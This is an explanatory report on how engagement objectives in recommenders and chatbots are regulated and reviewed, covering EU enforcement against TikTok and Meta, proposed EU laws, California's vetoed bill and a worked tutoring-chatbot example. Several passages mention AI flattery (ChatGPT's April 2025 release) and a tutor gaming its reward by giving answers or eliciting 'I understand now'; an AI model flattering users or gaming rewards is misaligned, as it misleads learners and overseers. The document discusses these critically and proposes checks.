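A guardrail metric is a measure that a new version must not worsen, whatever else it improves. Like most of the controls that companies and regulators use today, it applies after the objective is fixed. Such controls still have some value because companies keep retraining their models. YouTube, for example, has changed what its recommender optimizes several times since 2012, so a review that came too late for one model could have influenced the next.

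### Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. They must do this every year and before introducing functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, if necessary by changing their algorithms. An outside auditor checks their compliance each year, and the platforms later publish the assessments and audits.

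The duty to assess new functions had an early test in April 2024, when TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. The app gave people points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for vouchers. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA on the largest platforms, opened a case within weeks of the launch because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. The Commission did not have to wait for proof of harm. TikTok suspended the rewards and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

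A rewards program is clearly a new function, but a change in ranking weight may not be. When Facebook gave a substantial comment thirty times the value of a like, users saw no new button, and a company making such a change today could argue that no special assessment was needed. Even a company that accepted the duty to do an assessment could do it after training the model, when only the launch was still undecided.

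The DSA also requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommenders and the reasons for their relative importance, but it doesn't require them to publish the numerical weights. Meta's system cards list predictions without their weights, so they disclose a lot about the feed without revealing what it favors.

### TikTok and Meta in 2026

The Commission's enforcement gives some idea of what companies' own assessments say about objectives and what they leave out. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the Commission concluded that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. A company that rewards its teams for frequent visits would count the same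 figures as success.

The Commission criticized Meta more directly in July. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta had ignored information about how optimizing formats such as Reels could lead to excessive use. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". In its February notice to TikTok, it had asked only for "adapting its recommender system", alongside night-time breaks and limits on infinite scroll.

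On November 6 the European Commission turned to how TikTok ranks videos. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the main feed shows people more of whatever they have interacted with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. According to officials cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not analyzed them properly. The officials believed this was the first enforcement action anywhere against a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

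Investigators spent two and a half years developing their methods and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so TikTok couldn't solve the problem by deleting them. A video about what someone eats in a day may be harmless on its own but harmful to a teenager with an eating disorder who has watched three hundred of them. One official said the team hadn't needed the exact algorithm. That is reasonable for showing how the feed affects people, but several different objectives could produce the same repetition. The investigators also obtained internal documents, which would be better evidence of the objective.

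The remedy does concern the objective, because the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. Suppose a viewer watches sad videos to the end but keeps tapping "not interested". A ranker trained on viewing time treats each completed video as a success, while one that gave priority to explicit wishes would stop showing sad videos. According to the Commission, tapping the button on TikTok works only for a while. A practical difficulty is that few people give explicit feedback, as the rarity of hearts on Meta's chatbot showed.

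None of these findings is final, but each could lead to a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". A commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta case "contestable". The DSA never uses the term "addictive design", so the Commission has to argue from the general duties in Articles 34 and 35. If it succeeds, those duties would affect other platforms too. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) sees implications for every very large platform with a similar feed.

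### European proposals that come closer to the objective

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on September 17, 2026. It would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. Of the European rules and proposals here, the Act comes closest to regulating an objective before a company trains on it. The European Parliament had gone further, asking for a complete ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors, one of the demands listed in its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

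A good deal depends on the word "solely". Suppose a platform put two predictions on the same scale and ranked videos by

score = 0.99 × predicted watch time + 0.01 × match with the child's chosen interests.

The formula no longer relies solely on engagement, but it would produce almost the same feed. Lawmakers could demand a larger weight for the second term, but its prediction hardly differs from one video to the next, so no weight would change the order much. A regulator would learn more by removing the engagement signals in a test and counting how many recommended videos change.

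The KIDS Act would also cover chatbots that minors can use. Under Article 14, providers would have to assess risks before deployment and avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". But Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the article doesn't expressly address model training. A company could apparently still train on whether users keep talking, as Chai did, if the finished chatbot passed the assessment. Passing could be easy, because each message may look harmless and dependence may take months to develop. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for that in advance.

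The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on November 11, would apply to adults too. It would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), it would also clarify that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". Regulators could therefore object to a trick that keeps people scrolling even if they never buy anything. The same reasoning might apply to a companion app that tries to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye.

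Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would let people turn off addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Her objection is strong with respect to training objectives, because someone who turns off autoplay changes only their own screen, while the company can go on training its ranking model on the behavior of everyone who left it on.

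Neither proposal is law. The KIDS Act needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*), and so does the Digital Fairness Act. The Digital Fairness Act would apply twelve months after it came into force, which *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) describes as short for a law that would require companies across the EU to redesign their interfaces. Still, the two texts mark a change in legal language, because "addictive design" appears for the first time in the operative provisions of EU legislation (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*).

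### California's vetoed bill and the FTC's orders

California nearly adopted a rule about chatbot objectives in 2025. Its legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. That conduct included encouraging self-harm and, more unusually, optimizing engagement in a way that overrode the bill's safety requirements.

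The clause allowed engagement as an objective but in effect made safety a constraint, so a company could reward longer conversations only among replies that were already safe. If safety were instead a score added to the reward, a large enough gain in engagement could outweigh it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He supported its aim but argued that its restrictions were so broad that they might keep minors from using conversational AI at all. His objection has some merit, since almost any language model can foreseeably say something harmful if a user tries hard enough. It applies less to the engagement clause, which dealt with a choice the developer makes.

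A month before the veto, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. The answers could reveal launch criteria that no outsider has seen.

But the orders are part of a study and don't restrict what the companies may optimize. Such studies can also take years. The agency sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In that time, a chatbot company could train and retire several generations of models.

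### Long-term value as a legal standard

*Better Feeds*, the 2025 report by Moehring and colleagues for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, proposes a more general standard that feeds should serve long-term user value, meaning what people want when they think about their lives over time. It asks lawmakers to make this the default for minors. Platforms would have to publish their ranking weights and team targets. They would also have to run long-term holdout experiments, in which a small group of users doesn't get recent changes, so that everyone can see what those changes did over many months.

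Disclosing team metrics would affect objectives earliest. A team that expects its targets to become public has to defend them when it sets them, and a regulator could compare them with the product's description without waiting for a lawsuit.

But long-term value is as hard to measure as well-being, and a platform could satisfy a vague legal standard by choosing a survey question on which its feed already scores well. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring several measures and letting outside researchers write some of the questions.

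Feeds with less engagement may earn less, at least for a while, though a law that applied to every platform would ease platforms' fear of losing users to competitors. Publishing a feed's weights also makes it easier to game, because producers learn exactly which reactions to seek. This problem may be smaller than it appears, since publishers and Polish political parties worked out what Facebook rewarded without seeing the formula.

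In the United States, free speech may be the largest obstacle to such limits. The Supreme Court indicated in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed according to its own standards, but left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to how users behave. A company that says its feed merely gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that describes itself as an editor.

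Mandatory reviews face the same difficulty. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on a California requirement that companies report how their online products might harm children before launching them. The court thought the state was probably forcing companies to express opinions. A law that required companies to disclose only the objective, the weights and the test results would be limited to facts, so it might be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

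### Checks inside companies

Companies can review their own objectives without a new law. Since 2022, Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard has required teams to complete a written impact assessment early in development, covering the system's intended uses and the people it may affect. While applying the standard to its face-analysis service, Microsoft decided to retire features that were supposed to infer people's emotions. The review changed what the product was for, but it didn't involve a choice between metrics.

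In a review of the objective, someone would write down the goal, the proxy, the alternatives the team rejected and the reasons before training began. At CarCorp, this record would have shown that "quality" had come to mean a credit score above 500, and people who knew the borrowers could have objected while the objective was still easy to change.

Guardrail metrics are common, and one worked in both the Bing case and the case of Zinkevich's engineer Alice. But the company decides what a guardrail protects, and in 2020 Facebook chose to protect the count of meaningful social interactions.

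The wording of a guardrail matters as much as the metric. Many teams would block a launch only if a test showed statistically significant harm. Suppose a change lowers users' well-being by 0.01 standard deviations and the team surveys 6,400 people in each group. The test would detect the harm only about one time in twelve, so the change would nearly always pass. A stricter rule would allow a launch only if the test could rule out harm above an agreed size, so a small, noisy test would count against the new version.

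Holdout groups can reveal harm that a two-week test misses, as Facebook found when it removed its quality measures from some feeds, but they can also leave people exposed to known dangers. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that TikTok kept a group of about 10% of its users from receiving a change designed to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One member of the group was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022. TikTok's review concluded that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design" and found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them about sadness or personal struggles.

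The review doesn't establish that the protections would have saved him. But Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, reports that the group contained 15 million Americans and was meant to measure engagement. TikTok could have answered most questions about engagement with about 1% as many people, all of them adults. Detecting rare harms does take larger groups, but a company trying to do so should also decide in advance when to stop.

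*TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes a related allegation. New York says that thousands of users, including children, tried to turn on safety tools, such as one that resets recommendations, and that TikTok gave them versions that did nothing. A placebo can separate a tool's real effect from the reassurance of turning it on, but these users had asked for help and had no way of knowing that they hadn't received it. A better holdout would withhold new features meant to increase use and give everyone the protections.

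Some problems show up in conversation before they show up in any metric, as ChatGPT's flattery did in April 2025. A tester with a veto could have stopped that release, and OpenAI has since promised testers more say. But a tester could misuse a veto to block a new style they simply dislike. OpenAI could limit that risk by requiring examples from the tester and letting the veto expire unless a second group confirmed the problem within a few days. Delaying ChatGPT's update by a week would have been less disruptive than withdrawing it.

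Corporate charters are the earliest of these limits and the least specific about metrics. Directors of an American public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In Delaware, where many such companies register, only shareholders, not users, can sue to enforce that balance. The companion app Flourish has this legal form, though its charter may not be why its farewells are harmless. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, the same month ChatGPT's staff received their target for daily users.

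### Reviewing a tutoring chatbot

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a chatbot that teaches algebra to 13-year-olds. Its marketing team likes the phrase "the study buddy who's always there", but the head of teaching prefers "pupils learn to solve problems on their own". With the first description, the product team could reasonably count minutes of use or daily visits. The second suggests a test that pupils take without the chatbot. Because the descriptions lead to different metrics, the company should settle the wording before anybody proposes one.

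If it chooses the second, the team lists the candidate metrics and asks how a chatbot could raise each one without teaching anyone algebra.

| Candidate metric | How the chatbot could game it | Check that would catch it | Who can refuse the metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | Long explanations, small talk after the work is done | Compare minutes with later test scores | Head of teaching |
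| Thumbs-up | Praise, or simply giving the answer | Teachers read a random sample of popular replies | Head of teaching |
| Problems solved during practice | Giving away answers, choosing easy problems | A test without the chatbot | Head of data science |
| Test score a week later, without the chatbot | Drilling the test's own questions, losing weak pupils | New questions, and scores for every pupil who started | Outside examiner |

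Of these metrics, the number of problems solved during practice is the most tempting because it looks like learning. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared practice and exam scores among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A second version, with hints that teachers helped design, raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same as those of students with no chatbot. A company that judged the first version by practice scores alone would have had good reason to sell it.

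Our imaginary company runs a pilot of its own, with these invented results:

| Version | Minutes per day | Practice problems solved | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, gives answers on request | 22 | 88% | 54% |
| B, gives hints | 17 | 71% | 63% |
| No chatbot | – | 58% | 60% |

Version A does best on minutes and practice, but its pupils end up worse at algebra than pupils without a chatbot. The company should choose the delayed test as its launch metric and set a guardrail that no version may score below the classes without a chatbot. It needs about 1,600 scored pupils per version to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, so it should enroll 2,000 per version if a fifth are absent on test day. It would need more if it assigned versions to whole classes rather than individual pupils, because classmates tend to have similar scores.

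Pupils who give up on the chatbot must still take the test. Otherwise, a chatbot could raise the average score by boring struggling pupils until they left. If 100 pupils average 60% and the 20 weakest, who average 40%, drop out, the remaining 80 average 65% without having learned anything.

A score that arrives a week late is hard to use in training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of many thousands of replies. The engineers could train a reward model to predict, from a tutoring session, whether the pupil will later solve a similar problem alone. The chatbot may then learn to produce sessions that only look successful, for instance by getting pupils to say "I understand now". The outside examiner should therefore hide some test results from the engineers, as Netflix did with its contest ratings, and compare the predictions with them after each round of training. Training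 stops if the predictions increasingly differ from the results.

If the KIDS Act passed and its definition of a conversational chatbot covered this tutor, the company could not by default reuse what a pupil had said in earlier sessions, except for safety. That would make pupils less likely to become emotionally dependent on the tutor, but it would also prevent the tutor from taking into account that a pupil always drops the minus sign. The company could record such errors outside the chatbot, in the teacher's gradebook, and let the teacher set the next exercise, though its lawyers would have to check that this complied with the Act.

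Suppose that, a month before launch, the sales manager reports that schools are more likely to renew when pupils log in every day, and asks for the AI's training to include a small reward for daily visits. The request goes back to the head of teaching, whose bonus doesn't depend on renewals. She refuses, because a pupil who has mastered the week's algebra has no reason to log in on Friday. The chief executive can overrule her only in writing, giving the reasons and the new weight on the same page as the original purpose. The schools receive a copy before they sign.
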